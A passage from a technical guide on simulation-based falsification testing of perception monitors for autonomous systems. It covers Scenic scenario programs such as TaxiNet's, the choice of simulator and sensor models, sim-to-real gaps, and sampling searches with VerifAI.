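Failing to report a car hidden behind a building is not a detector error, but a program using Scenic 2's visibility labels would count it as one. The search would then return "misses" that no monitor could have caught.

The `until` in that line comes from temporal logic. Scenic 2 offered only "always" and "eventually", so a rule about the order in which three cars enter an intersection had to be written as an eight-line monitor.

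### How Scenic draws a scene and what makes it slow

Scenic draws scenes by rejection sampling. It picks all the random values, checks the requirements, and starts again if any requirement fails. This gives exactly the distribution that the program defines. However, it takes many attempts if the requirements are hard to meet, and it never finishes if they are impossible. Fremont, Kim and colleagues needed at most several hundred attempts for every reasonable scenario they tried, which took a few seconds. ScenicRules sets a limit of 2,000 attempts in its example configuration.

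To reduce the number of attempts, Scenic first prunes the space by removing positions that can't work. It can shrink the road by the smallest distance from a car's centre to its edge, since a car centred any closer to the verge would stick out. It can also use speed limits. For example, if a car must reach an intersection within 10 seconds and never drives faster than 15 metres a second, it has to start within 150 metres, so on a road a kilometre long Scenic can rule out 85% of the starting points in advance. Fremont, Kim and colleagues found that pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more.

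Detailed shapes slow down sampling, because checking whether two 3D meshes intersect takes a lot of computation. Vin and colleagues use shortcuts for the easy cases, which make sampling 10 to 1,000 times faster.

Running a simulation usually takes much longer than sampling a scene. Viswanadha and colleagues ran between 51 and 76 simulations in half an hour, or roughly one every 24 to 35 seconds. Requirements about what happens during a run can therefore slow down testing. Scenic can check "the car is less than 30 metres away at the start" before the simulator starts, but it must run the simulation to check "the car eventually enters the intersection", and it discards the whole run if the car never does.

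### The TaxiNet program line by line

Torfah and colleagues print the program that describes TaxiNet's test conditions, slightly updated from the original study. Without comments, it is about ten lines long. The first sets the time of day:

```
param zulu_time = (Range(6, 18) + 8) * 60 * 60
```

The time is between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The program adds eight hours to get Greenwich Mean Time, which X-Plane uses, and converts the result to seconds. A time of 6 p.m. becomes 26:00, which X-Plane has to treat as 2 a.m. the next day. `param` marks a global parameter, which has no meaning in Scenic itself, and separate interface code has to pass it to the simulator.

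The program then chooses clouds and rain together, in a single weighted draw between two options. One option has weight 2 and gives any of six cloud types with no rain:

```
(Uniform(0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), 0): 2
```

The other has weight 1 and gives one of cloud types 3 to 5, with a rain setting between 25% and 100%:

```
(Uniform(3, 4, 5), Range(0.25, 1)): 1
```

Two more lines store the results as the parameters `cloud_type` and `rain_percent`. It rains in a third of the runs, and never with cloud types 0 to 2.

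A single draw for rain and clouds is better than the alternatives. Scenic doesn't allow an `if` that depends on a random value, except inside behaviours, because this restriction makes sampling more efficient. A requirement would work but would change how often it rains. If the program drew rain and clouds separately and rejected every scene with rain from cloud types 0 to 2, it would discard half of the rainy scenes and none of the dry ones, so it would rain in a fifth of the runs instead of a third. Any requirement can shift probabilities in this way.

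The last statement places the aircraft:

```
ego = Plane at Range(-8, 8) @ Range(0, 2000),
    facing Range(-30, 30) deg
```

The plane starts up to 8 metres left or right of the centreline, somewhere in the first 2,000 metres of the runway, and points up to 30 degrees away from the runway's direction. The program contains no other objects, and it defines no behaviours because TaxiNet and its controller steer the plane. The `@` operator joins the two coordinates. In Scenic 3, `new` must come before `Plane`.

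The program also shows how easy it is to leave out a condition. The rain setting is either zero or at least 25%, so the program never simulates drizzle. If TaxiNet fails in drizzle that a monitor treats as dry weather, no search of this program will find that miss. The program also leaves out wind, night and other aircraft.

### Adding a feature that the monitor doesn't use

Torfah and colleagues mention skid marks as something that might confuse TaxiNet. They expect a small patch to cause brief errors from which the aircraft recovers, and a long one to push it off course. Three more lines add skid marks to the program:

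```
param skid_gap = VerifaiRange(0, 200)
param skid_length = VerifaiRange(0, 300)
param skid_darkness = VerifaiRange(0, 1)
```

Three parameters set how many metres ahead of the aircraft the marks begin, how far they extend along the centreline, and how dark they are. Their ranges are guesses for this example. A length of zero gives the original program, so the new space of test conditions includes the old one.

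Scenic picks the value of a `Range` at random, while VerifAI picks the value of a `VerifaiRange`. For VerifAI to pick the time of day or the starting position too, the engineer would have to change those lines in the same way.

These lines have no effect until someone writes the interface code that draws the marks. If that code ignores the three parameters, the program still runs without an error and the search reports no misses due to skid marks. A quick check is to run the program twice, with the darkness at 0 and at 1, and compare the camera images.

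A monitor that uses only the time and the weather gives the same score for all values of the three new parameters. The alarm term in the miss formula therefore stays constant as the marks change, and only the sizes of the breach and the perception error can guide the search. These are enough, because changing the marks cannot make the monitor raise an alarm.

### Choosing which features to vary

Viswanadha and colleagues chose their parameters by observing which ones seemed to produce interesting and varied simulations. This is reasonable for testing a driving system, but when testing a monitor, the choice should also reflect what the monitor relies on.

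The list of test conditions can start with whatever causes the perception system to make errors. To find such causes, Fremont, Kim and colleagues studied a scene in which a car-detecting network had mistaken one car for three. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. When they varied the car's model and colour, precision (the share of detections that were correct) rose from 33% on the original image to 80%. When they varied only the background, it rose to 51%. The car's appearance therefore mattered more than the background. Later variations showed that its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also mattered, and varying only the weather would have revealed none of these causes.

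The next group is conditions that can make the monitor fail, which depend on the proxy it uses. Testing a monitor that compares the camera with the lidar requires conditions that affect both, such as heavy fog. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images should be tested on scenes that look ordinary but still cause errors. If the monitor uses a rain sensor, the simulation must include sensor errors. These are easy to forget because the simulator has the exact rain setting, but a monitor that reads that value directly has a perfect sensor, which no real aircraft has.

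The most valuable features to vary are those that can cause perception errors without the monitor detecting them. The wetness of a runway after a shower is a good candidate, because reflections might confuse the camera while the rain sensor reports dry weather. The TaxiNet program controls rain with a single number, so this case can't occur unless X-Plane keeps the runway wet by itself or the engineer adds wetness as a separate feature. The program should generally also vary features that the monitor can't measure, because otherwise the search can't find the misses they cause.

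Finally, the simulator has to be able to render the feature. If it can't, the engineer should record the feature as untested, so that nobody later mistakes the absence of misses for evidence of safety.

Each range also needs evidence, such as weather records for the airport or photographs of its runway. Fully dark skid marks 300 metres long may not exist anywhere, and if they don't, a miss that depends on them doesn't matter. When the evidence is unclear, a range that is too wide is usually better than one that is too narrow, because an engineer can discard an implausible miss later but can't recover one that the program excluded. The drawback is that a search that learns from earlier runs may use all its remaining runs on implausible conditions, because failures are easiest to find there.

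The list also has to be short. With five values each, the six features of the TaxiNet program have 15,625 combinations, which would take about 130 hours at 30 seconds a run. Adding the three skid-mark features would raise that to nearly two million combinations and almost two years. A search doesn't have to try every combination, but features that turn out not to matter still use up runs.

### OpenSCENARIO and plain ranges

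The simplest alternative to Scenic for describing test conditions is a list of parameters with a range for each, which VerifAI also accepts. The car industry uses OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the association ASAM. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, count it among the widely used formats for exchanging scenarios. Its XML form is a file that describes one scenario as a series of events with triggers. The newer form, OpenSCENARIO DSL, is a language in which engineers state constraints. One forerunner of the DSL was M-SDL, which Fremont, Kim and colleagues compare with Scenic. Like Scenic, M-SDL has constraints and reusable modules, but it makes probability distributions optional, has less high-level geometry, and describes only road traffic.

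| | Plain ranges | OpenSCENARIO XML | OpenSCENARIO DSL | Scenic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | One range per parameter, with no links between them | Optional, in a separate file | Optional, alongside constraints | Every program defines a distribution |
| Dynamic behaviour | Fixed by the simulator script | Events with triggers | Modules in sequence or in parallel | Reactive behaviours, interrupts and modules |
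| Tool support | Any simulator with adjustable settings | Many commercial and open-source driving tools | Fewer tools than the XML form | Interfaces to CARLA, MetaDrive, Webots and X-Plane, among others |

For TaxiNet, plain ranges would almost be enough, because the starting position, heading and time don't depend on each other. The exception is rain, which plain ranges would produce from the wrong clouds. Scenic becomes more useful when a scene has several objects that must not overlap and must react to the vehicle. A car maker with a large library of OpenSCENARIO files has a good reason to keep using them, but its engineers would have to add ranges to vary them in a search.

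New versions of Scenic can break existing programs. According to Scenic's release notes, a program written for version 2.1 should also work in 2.5 but not necessarily in 3.0. Bauerfeind and colleagues had to update 40 published programs from version 2 before they could use them.

### Benchmarks and programs written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have used Scenic to build shared collections of test scenarios. In *ScenicRules*, the largest of these studies, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) offer 200 programs for common situations, 27 for near-accidents, and 19 driving rules in order of priority. To choose the common situations, they counted the possible combinations of manoeuvres and positions, and found 3,232 for two other cars and a pedestrian. They picked 100 of these so that every other combination differs from at least one of the 100 in no more than two of seven attributes.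 The same method could be used to choose combinations of weather, road type and obstacle for a monitor test.

The rules cover driving, such as collisions, clearance and comfort, but not perception. An engineer testing a monitor can therefore reuse the scenarios but has to add a formula for missed hazards.

Chang and colleagues based the near-accident programs on collision reports from California. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote each one in about 30 seconds, and most needed only minor corrections by hand. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in *Chat2Scenic*, where they tested language models on 123 descriptions from regulations, crash data and a driving competition. Without help, Gemini 3 Flash didn't write a single program that ran. With instructions about Scenic, worked examples and a method that builds the program piece by piece, 76% of its programs ran.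 Overall accuracy was 58% after human evaluators compared the scenes with the descriptions. Two earlier methods with the same model reached about 11%. The open-source models they tested hardly ever produced a program that ran.

Bauerfeind and colleagues compared 13 models on 30 descriptions. GPT-4o produced 20 working simulations, and Qwen2.5Coder 14B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, produced 23. Eleven experts scored the results of five of the models. GPT-4o scored highest, at 52.8 out of 100, while the reference programs got 93.8. Stronger models have come out since both studies, so success rates are probably higher now.

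Compilation rates alone can be misleading. Bauerfeind and colleagues note that a file containing only comments counts as a valid Scenic program. They also cite a study in which 99.9% of a fine-tuned model's programs compiled, but only 58.7% of these produced a valid simulation.

For monitor testing, the worst outcome is a program that runs but describes the wrong test conditions. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the best setup got the road layout right in 91% of cases, but the moving and static objects right in only 58%. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, or makes the pedestrian cross too late to matter, the program still runs without an error and the search finds no missed hazards in those scenes. An engineer can catch most of these mistakes by sampling a few dozen scenes from the program and watching them before the search begins.

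## Choosing the simulator and sensor models

A scenario program produces a list of objects, positions and weather settings, but a perception system needs sensor data. A simulator can render camera images, lidar points or radar returns for the real perception network to process. It can also leave out the sensors and distort the true object positions with a perception error model, which is a statistical model of the mistakes the network tends to make. This choice determines which monitors a search can test and which missed hazards it can find.

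### Rendering the sensor data or modelling the errors

According to *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), physics-based sensor simulation takes so much computation that it hinders real-time tests of the full driving software. An error model avoids this computation, but building one requires comparing a real detector's output with the ground truth in labelled recordings. *PEM* (2023) describes how to build such models from public datasets.

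Engineers can also choose the errors by hand. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while five other vehicles had the right of way. In 9,661 of their 18,356 runs, they altered the data on its way from perception to control. Depending on the run, they deleted a vehicle, added one that didn't exist, blanked out a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide, rotated positions by 5 to 25 degrees, changed all distances by up to 100%, or delivered the data about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late. All of these errors except the wrong distances significantly raised the odds of a collision. The wrong distances only reduced the gap to the nearest vehicle. These results show how the car reacts to each error, but not how often a real detector would make it.

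An error model produces only the errors that its designers put in. Nascimento and colleagues note that some models calculate errors from the objects in the scene, so they can delete or shift a pedestrian but can't add one that isn't there. An error model also can't reveal a new cause of errors. For example, the skid marks added to the TaxiNet program would have no effect in an error model unless someone had already measured how skid marks change TaxiNet's estimates.

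How long errors last also matters. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the error model draws each frame separately. At ten frames a second, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a full second is about one in ten billion. A real detector that can't make out a pedestrian against a dark wall may miss them for the whole second. A monitor that checks consistency over time would face only brief misses in the simulation, which are easy to catch, so it would look better than it is. To avoid this, some researchers use error models that learn from recorded data how long errors last.

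An error model can't test a monitor that reads camera images or the network's internal activity, because the simulation contains neither. An engineer could model the monitor's alarms statistically as well, but the search would then find gaps in that model instead of gaps in the monitor.

| What the monitor checks | With rendered sensor data | With an error model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Can test it, if the simulation includes faults in the rain sensor or clock | Can test it, if the errors depend on the conditions |
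| Consistency over time | Can test it | Can test it, if errors last as long as real ones |
| Agreement between sensors | Can test it, if fog and rain affect every sensor | Can test it only if the model includes errors that sensors share |
| Images or internal activity | Can test it, but the rendering may affect the alarm | Can't test it |

Engineers can also use the two approaches in sequence. They can first inject errors, as Sadeghi and colleagues did, to find with little computation which error sequences make the car crash, and then render scenes to see whether the real network ever produces those sequences. For the final test of a monitor, rendering is usually worth the extra computation. When Cheng and colleagues tested EvoEye, their self-retraining monitor, they ran the driving system Apollo with its complete chain from sensors to control instead of feeding it true positions from CARLA.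 Even so, they list imperfect simulated sensing as a limitation.

### Where camera, lidar and radar models depart from reality

A simulator's sensor model produces sensor data from a virtual scene. CARLA and X-Plane produce camera images the way a video game does. The engine stores each object as a mesh of small faces covered with surface textures. For each frame, it estimates how much light from the sun and sky reaches each visible face and how much of it bounces towards the camera. Each frame has to be computed in a fraction of a second, so the engine uses approximations. These tend to be worst where light takes a complicated path, for instance in soft shadows, on wet asphalt or when a low sun shines into the lens. A real camera also adds noise, flare and exposure errors, which the sensor model has to imitate.

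*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) compares a real camera recording with a similar simulation and marks four differences: the overall look of the image, the model of the cars, the road markings, and the rendering of other road users. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark that rebuilds real junctions in CARLA, measures some of this gap. By its own similarity scores, lanes matched the real junctions at 91% and plants at 80%, but surrounding buildings at only 50%. These scores don't show whether the differences would affect a detector, but the buildings matter if a network's errors come from shop windows or from pedestrians in front of dark walls.

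Rain leaves drops on the lens, makes the road reflective, weakens lidar returns and produces spray behind lorries. A simulator has to model each effect separately, and a single rain setting may control only some of them. The conditions in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla crashes, such as glare, fog and dust, are similarly hard to render. A search for the misses that caused those crashes would therefore rely on some of the weakest parts of the simulator.

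For lidar, the simulator traces the path of each laser pulse until it hits a surface. CARLA's model also includes weakening of the signal, randomly missing points and losses from outside disturbances, according to *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025). The strength of the returning pulse is harder to simulate because lidar usually works in near-infrared light, where a texture made for a camera doesn't determine how much of the pulse a surface reflects. *NIDAR* (2026), a paper on reconstructing this signal, finds that simulators based on game engines omit the strength or approximate it with rules of thumb. A monitor that uses weak returns as a sign of fog or dirt would get little useful information from such a simulator.

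A simulator's weather settings can also affect one sensor and not another. If the fog setting changes only the camera image, and the engineer doesn't adjust the lidar's signal loss separately, the simulated lidar detects objects in thick fog as well as in clear air. A monitor that compares the two sensors will then raise an alarm whenever the camera misses a car, and the search will never find the case where both sensors miss it.

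The shapes of simulated objects also cause errors. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) compares real scans from roadside lidars with scans from a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real site. Cars in the twin were 15% shorter than real ones and returned half as many points, and trucks were 2.6 metres too short. When detectors trained on the twin processed real scans, two thirds of the pedestrians they reported with confidence were on street clutter that the twin lacked. Engineers searching inside the twin would never see those errors.

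*A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) proposes a simple check that counts the points on objects at each distance in real and simulated scans and compares the two curves. The method isn't meant to predict how a driving system will behave. *Fixing the Twin* gives a reason for caution about density scores in general, because matching the density of real scans was enough to reach the best possible similarity score without modelling any objects.

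Radar is the hardest of the three sensors to simulate. The most accurate method solves the equations of electromagnetism for the whole scene, but *RadarSplat* (2025) describes it as needing a lot of computation. Ray tracing is faster and can include multipath, where a signal bounces off several surfaces before it returns, but it depends on scenes built by hand. CARLA users can add a radar simulator called C-Shenron, which *RLM* (2025) used to generate about 880,000 radar frames for training.

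Two indoor studies show how much simulated radar can differ from real radar. *Sim2Radar* (2026) lists systematic differences in the number of points, the noise and the area covered. In *RadarTwin* (2026), the simulator exaggerated the contrast between materials about 25-fold on a logarithmic energy scale, because multipath blurs real returns together. The simulator was better at ranking objects by a given feature. In one building, simulated and real rankings were positively correlated for 78% of the features. In a falsification search, simulated radar is therefore probably more reliable for predicting which of two objects gives the stronger return than for predicting whether a return is strong enough to trigger an alarm.

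### Game engines, reconstructed drives and generated video

With a game engine, an engineer can change anything in the scene, including all six features of the TaxiNet program, but the images look artificial. Since about 2020, researchers have also built virtual scenes from recorded drives. One method, the neural radiance field, is a neural network trained on photographs of a place to calculate the colour seen from any point in any direction. Another, Gaussian splatting, represents the place as many small, blurry, coloured blobs, which a computer can draw much faster.

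*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi et al., 2026) tested a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, both on a real street and in simulations of it. The network steered a test vehicle along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich at 20 km/h and completed all three runs. In a CARLA copy of the street with ordinary CARLA images, it failed all three times, after 20 to 23% of the route. When Gaussian splatting supplied the images, it completed all three again. Gaussian splatting also reduced the distance between the simulated and real images, by a standard measure, from 245.9 to 37.7.

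The driving still differed from the real runs. With Gaussian splatting, the car was outside the driving corridor at 67% of the recorded points, by about half a metre on average at those points. This makes no difference for a network that only has to get down the street, but half a metre is a third of the limit if the requirement is a distance from the centreline, as for TaxiNet. The comparison also covers just one street, with parked cars and no moving traffic.

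In that case, the ordinary CARLA images produced failures that didn't happen on the real street. A simulator can also be easier than reality and miss failures that the real system has, which is worse for a safety test. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this false confidence. They reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the sim-to-real gap, and only 61 of these report measurements for more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety. This makes it hard to tell which differences in an image change a test result.

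The gap also depends on the network under test. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested two steering networks on real images and similar simulated ones. The average difference in prediction error between the two image types was 0.027 for one network and 0.079 for the other, possibly because the second relied too heavily on the texture of real photographs. Measurements made with one network therefore don't carry over to another, and probably not to a retrained version of the same one.

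Reconstructed scenes are hard to change. The usual reconstruction makes the light at the time of recording part of the scene's colours. *DecoupleGS* (2026), a method that tries to fix this, explains that inserted cars don't pick up matching shadows or reflections, and that rendering can slow down severely when there are many of them. The picture also gets worse when the camera moves far from the recorded path. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) measures this loss of quality by rebuilding a scene from the front camera alone, rendering the front-left camera's view, and checking whether a detector finds the same objects in the rendered and real pictures.

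For TaxiNet, a reconstructed runway would have the same time of day, clouds and rain as the recording. An engineer could still vary the starting position and heading within limits. This would suit a search for misses caused by odd viewing angles, but not for those that depend on the weather.

Generative simulators need no three-dimensional scene. Many of them use a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to draw the camera view from a layout of the road and the objects on it. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 14 studies used diffusion models to narrow the gap and six used neural rendering. Generated scenes can vary freely in weather and light, but the miss formula takes its ground truth from the layout, and the model is not guaranteed to draw what the layout contains. If it leaves out a pedestrian, the search will record a perception error when the detector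 correctly reports an empty road.

### Matching outputs and matching evidence

Most comparisons of real and simulated scenes check whether the network gives the same answer in both. But a network can give the same answer for a different reason, such as steering by the sky instead of the lane markings, and may then fail in different situations. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether matching answers indicate that the network relies on the same evidence in both scenes.

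One study took 96 matched scenes from KITTI, a set of recorded drives, and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-made copy of some of those drives that follows the real camera frame by frame. It trained ten diffusion models to generate an image of each scene. The first was trained only to reproduce the Virtual KITTI 2 image. The other nine were also trained to preserve a perception model's output (three generators), the evidence behind that output (three), or the evidence grouped by type of object (three). Three fixed perception models then predicted a steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines from each generated image.

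To find the evidence, an optimiser looks for a small change to the pixels that shifts a model's output by a set amount. Places where the pixels have to change a lot are decisive for that output. Safaei and colleagues average this map of changes over a 16 by 16 grid, which gives 256 values for the real image, $\tilde M(x_r)$, and 256 for the synthetic one, $\tilde M(x_s)$. Their metric, decisive-feature fidelity (DFF), is the mean squared difference between the two:

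$$\mathrm{DFF} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{p=1}^{256}\big(\tilde M(x_r)_p - \tilde M(x_s)_p\big)^2$$

A lower DFF is better, despite the name, and zero means the two maps are identical. Another version first groups the grid cells by what they show, such as road, pole or sky, to show which objects gained or lost importance.

Safaei and colleagues found that output agreement was a poor guide to whether the perception models relied on matching evidence. Its rank correlation with DFF, which is low when the evidence matches, was −0.14 for the drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering. A good guide would have a strongly negative correlation. How closely the generated image resembled its target was also a poor guide. In 426 of the 2,880 combinations of scene, generator and perception model (14.8%), the image and output ranked high for similarity while the evidence ranked high for mismatch.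 The share would be 13.5% if the similarity and mismatch rankings were unrelated. In the synthetic images, the models relied less on poles, traffic lights and vegetation.

A metric that measured nothing would also produce weak correlations, so the researchers built a case with a known answer. They retrained two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch added, so that one learned to steer by the patch and the other learned to ignore it and use the road. On 60 test images where the patch encoded the original model's answer, the outputs of the two copies agreed with the original equally well. DFF was 2.1 times higher for the copy that used the patch, so the metric detected a difference that the outputs didn't show.

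This check worked only for steering, and a similar one failed for the other two models. Safaei and colleagues also tried a second method of finding the evidence. It largely agreed with the first for the drivable area (a rank correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The DFF of a single image therefore means little for steering and lane lines, and this noise alone could weaken the correlation with the outputs. Noise is a less likely explanation for the weak correlation in the drivable-area model, because the two methods agree there.

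The drivable area from the first generator's images overlapped with the one from the real photographs by only 38% on average, so "high" output agreement in this study means high only relative to the other images. Safaei and colleagues treat the three generators tuned for steering as failures because their images were so poor, but leaving them out doesn't change the conclusion. Training a generator to preserve the evidence gave no significant improvement over the first one.

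The 96 scenes come from three drives, and a repeat on 60 scenes from two other drives in the same collection gave correlations near zero. The study used single images from one camera, with no monitor and no driving based on the results, so it can't show whether a shift in evidence would create or hide a missed hazard. It does undermine a common argument for trusting a simulator, that the detector finds the same objects in both versions of a scene. Computing the metric takes about a second per image and model, so engineers can use it to pick scenes for closer inspection, but Safaei and colleagues advise against reading a low value as proof that the simulation is valid.

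### When every rendered image looks unfamiliar

If a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs uses real photographs as its reference, any rendered image may count as unfamiliar, and the monitor may raise an alarm in every frame. In the miss formula, the alarm term is the highest score in the window minus the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and every rendered image scores at least 0.7, this term is at least 0.2. The robustness is then also at least 0.2, so no run counts as a miss, however badly perception fails. The lack of misses can then be mistaken for evidence that the monitor works perfectly.

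No published study appears to have measured how often a perception monitor raises alarms on rendered versions of driving scenes that it accepts in real footage. The nearest evidence comes from image classification. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that detectors of unfamiliar inputs respond more strongly to changes in how images look than to new kinds of object. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) also shows that detectors tend to flag familiar objects once their appearance changes. Even the detector that performed best under these changes dropped from 72.85 to 66.17 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Replacing photographs with game graphics also changes appearance, so driving images are likely to show the same effect, but its size is unknown.

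SelfOracle is a monitor that learns what normal driving looks like and raises an alarm when an image departs from it. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which introduced it, reports false alarm rates of 10% against a target of 5%, and 5% against a target of 1%. The researchers attribute the excess to test tracks that looked different from the training tracks, even where conditions weren't extreme enough to cause trouble.

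Before a search, engineers can run the monitor on a few dozen ordinary, safe simulated scenes. If it alarms in most of them, its alarms during the search won't show whether it detected a hazard.

Recalibrating the monitor on rendered images, either by raising the threshold or by replacing the collection of normal images, makes the search work again, but the search then tests a different monitor. Suppose the engineer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 so that only 1% of safe rendered scenes cause an alarm. If a rendered scene with skid marks scores 0.8, the search reports a miss. The monitor on the real runway still has a threshold of 0.5, and no one knows what a photograph of the same skid marks would score. The miss might be real, or it might exist only in the recalibrated monitor. The recalibrated monitor can also catch a hazard that the real one would miss.

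Some researchers avoid the mismatch by using synthetic images throughout. Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector on images from Google Earth and built the monitors from the same images. They left out the real footage in their test set to avoid having to adapt the network to it. This keeps the network and monitor consistent, but the results apply to real landings only if the gap between synthetic and real images is small, which the experiment didn't test. A detector can also learn to recognise the simulator itself. *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a set of driving videos for testing anomaly detectors, includes real clips so that a model can't do well just by learning CARLA's style of rendering.

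The missing measurement wouldn't be hard to make. *DrivIng* (2026) provides recorded drives and a 6 by 4 kilometre CARLA copy of the area, where a script can replay each drive with similar vehicles in the same positions. An engineer could run the unchanged monitor on both versions and compare the scores frame by frame. If the scores on rendered frames are higher by a roughly constant amount, a shifted threshold is defensible. If the difference varies with the scene, no single threshold will work, and the engineer should test that monitor on recorded data instead.

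Imperfect rendering affects the perception errors but not the output of a monitor that doesn't use the images. For example, TaxiNet's monitor uses the time of day and the weather, so it gives the same result in X-Plane as it would on a real runway, provided that the simulated sensors supply realistic readings.

### What engineers trust simulation to test

Practitioners make similar distinctions. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving, each from a different company, in six countries. Two wanted to move suitable tests into simulation because physical tests are expensive, slow and sometimes dangerous. The interviewees as a group judged a simulator by its purpose, so one that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception or anything else that depends on sensor effects or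 hardware timing.

The interviewees considered perception especially hard to test. Two of them said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. The interviewees regarded Gaussian splatting as an improvement, but still weak on materials, reflections and objects that change shape. To test hardware faults and delays, companies connect the real computer or the whole vehicle to a simulation. They test the remaining effects on test tracks and public roads.

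The researchers already knew seven of the nine interviewees or had met them through earlier work with companies, and the study relies on the interviewees' own accounts of their practice. The interviews covered driving systems in general and didn't ask about perception monitors. By the companies' reasoning, a search with rendered images is better evidence about when the vehicle needs an alarm than about whether a monitor that reads images would raise one.

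One interviewee noted that engineers often develop a network on powerful computers and then compress it to fit the vehicle's hardware. The compressed version may behave differently, and better rendering can't solve this problem. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity could be affected even more than the network's output, since compression changes that activity directly. The simulation should therefore run the compressed network, with a monitor calibrated on it, at the speed it reaches in the vehicle. If the network runs faster in the simulator, an alarm that arrives in time there may come too late on the road.

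## Searching for missed hazards with VerifAI and similar tools

Engineers who have a formula for a miss, a scenario program and a simulator still have to decide which test cases to run. The choice matters because runs are slow. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) timed a complete driving system in CARLA. One scenario took 176 seconds on average, and the simulator accounted for 98% of that time. At this speed, ten hours of computing gives about 200 runs.

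VerifAI is an open-source toolkit from Berkeley that automates these choices. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes four modules: one that defines what can vary, a sampler that picks test cases, one that scores finished runs, and a table of results. The simulator is a separate program that exchanges messages with VerifAI over a network connection, so engineers can replace it or attach several at once.

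### One run from start to finish

The feature space lists everything that the search may vary. VerifAI can read it from a Scenic program, or from a few lines of Python. Three of the TaxiNet features would look like this, following the pattern in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* guide:

```
space = FeatureSpace({
    'start': Feature(Box([-8, 8], [0, 2000])),
    'cloud_type': Feature(Categorical(*range(6))),
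    'skid_length': Feature(Box([0, 300]))
})
sampler = FeatureSampler.crossEntropySamplerFor(space)
```

`Box` stands for a continuous range and `Categorical` for a list of options. The last line chooses the sampler.

The sampler picks a value for every feature, for example a start 1 metre left of the centreline, cloud type 2 and 240 metres of skid marks. VerifAI sends these values to the simulator, which for TaxiNet is X-Plane. TaxiNet and its controller steer the aircraft while the perception monitor runs in shadow mode. At the end of the run, the simulator returns a trace of the aircraft's true position, TaxiNet's estimate and the monitor's score at every time step.

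The scoring module turns the trace into a number. (Dreossi and colleagues call this module the property monitor, but it only checks finished runs and is unrelated to the perception monitor.) The module accepts formulas in metric temporal logic or ordinary program code. The miss formula is probably easier to write in code because it has scaled margins and an alarm window. In the earlier example, where the aircraft drifts 3 metres off the centreline without an alarm, the scaled result is −0.2, so the run is a miss.

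VerifAI adds the run to its error table, which has one row for each counterexample and one column for each feature. Safe runs go into a separate table. The sampler then uses the combined value of −0.2 to help pick the next test case, and the cycle repeats until the time runs out. The breach, the perception error and the highest alarm score are also worth recording, because the combined value doesn't show which of the three decided the result.

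Dreossi and colleagues demonstrated the cycle on a simulated car that had to drive around a broken-down vehicle and traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search varied the objects' positions and angles, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network didn't detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. The car had no perception monitor, but a monitor that checks only the weather and time of day would have missed this hazard.

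### Random and Halton sampling

Random sampling draws each test case from the distribution in the scenario program and ignores earlier results. If 0.5% of runs are misses, it takes 200 runs on average to find one, and there is a 37% chance that 200 runs will contain none. However, the share of misses is a fair estimate of the miss rate for that mixture of conditions. The runs are also independent, so engineers can spread them over as many computers as they have.

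A Halton sequence spreads points more evenly than random sampling, which leaves gaps and clumps. For a feature scaled from 0 to 1, the sequence in base 2 begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8. Each feature uses a different base, usually a prime number, so that the features don't change in step. Dreossi and colleagues found these sequences effective for falsification.

Halton sequences work less well with many features. With nine features, as in the TaxiNet program with skid marks, the last two would use the bases 19 and 23. Over the first 18 runs, their values rise together from 1/19 and 1/23 to 18/19 and 18/23. If these two features are the length and darkness of the skid marks, none of those runs combines long marks with a faint colour. Some implementations shuffle the sequence to avoid this.

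Samplers that ignore earlier results can also help set *L*, the time the fallback needs. Dreossi and colleagues recreated a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit a self-driving car going straight while stopped traffic blocked each car's view of the other. They varied the starting positions to find how much warning the self-driving car would have needed to avoid the crash reliably.

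### Simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation

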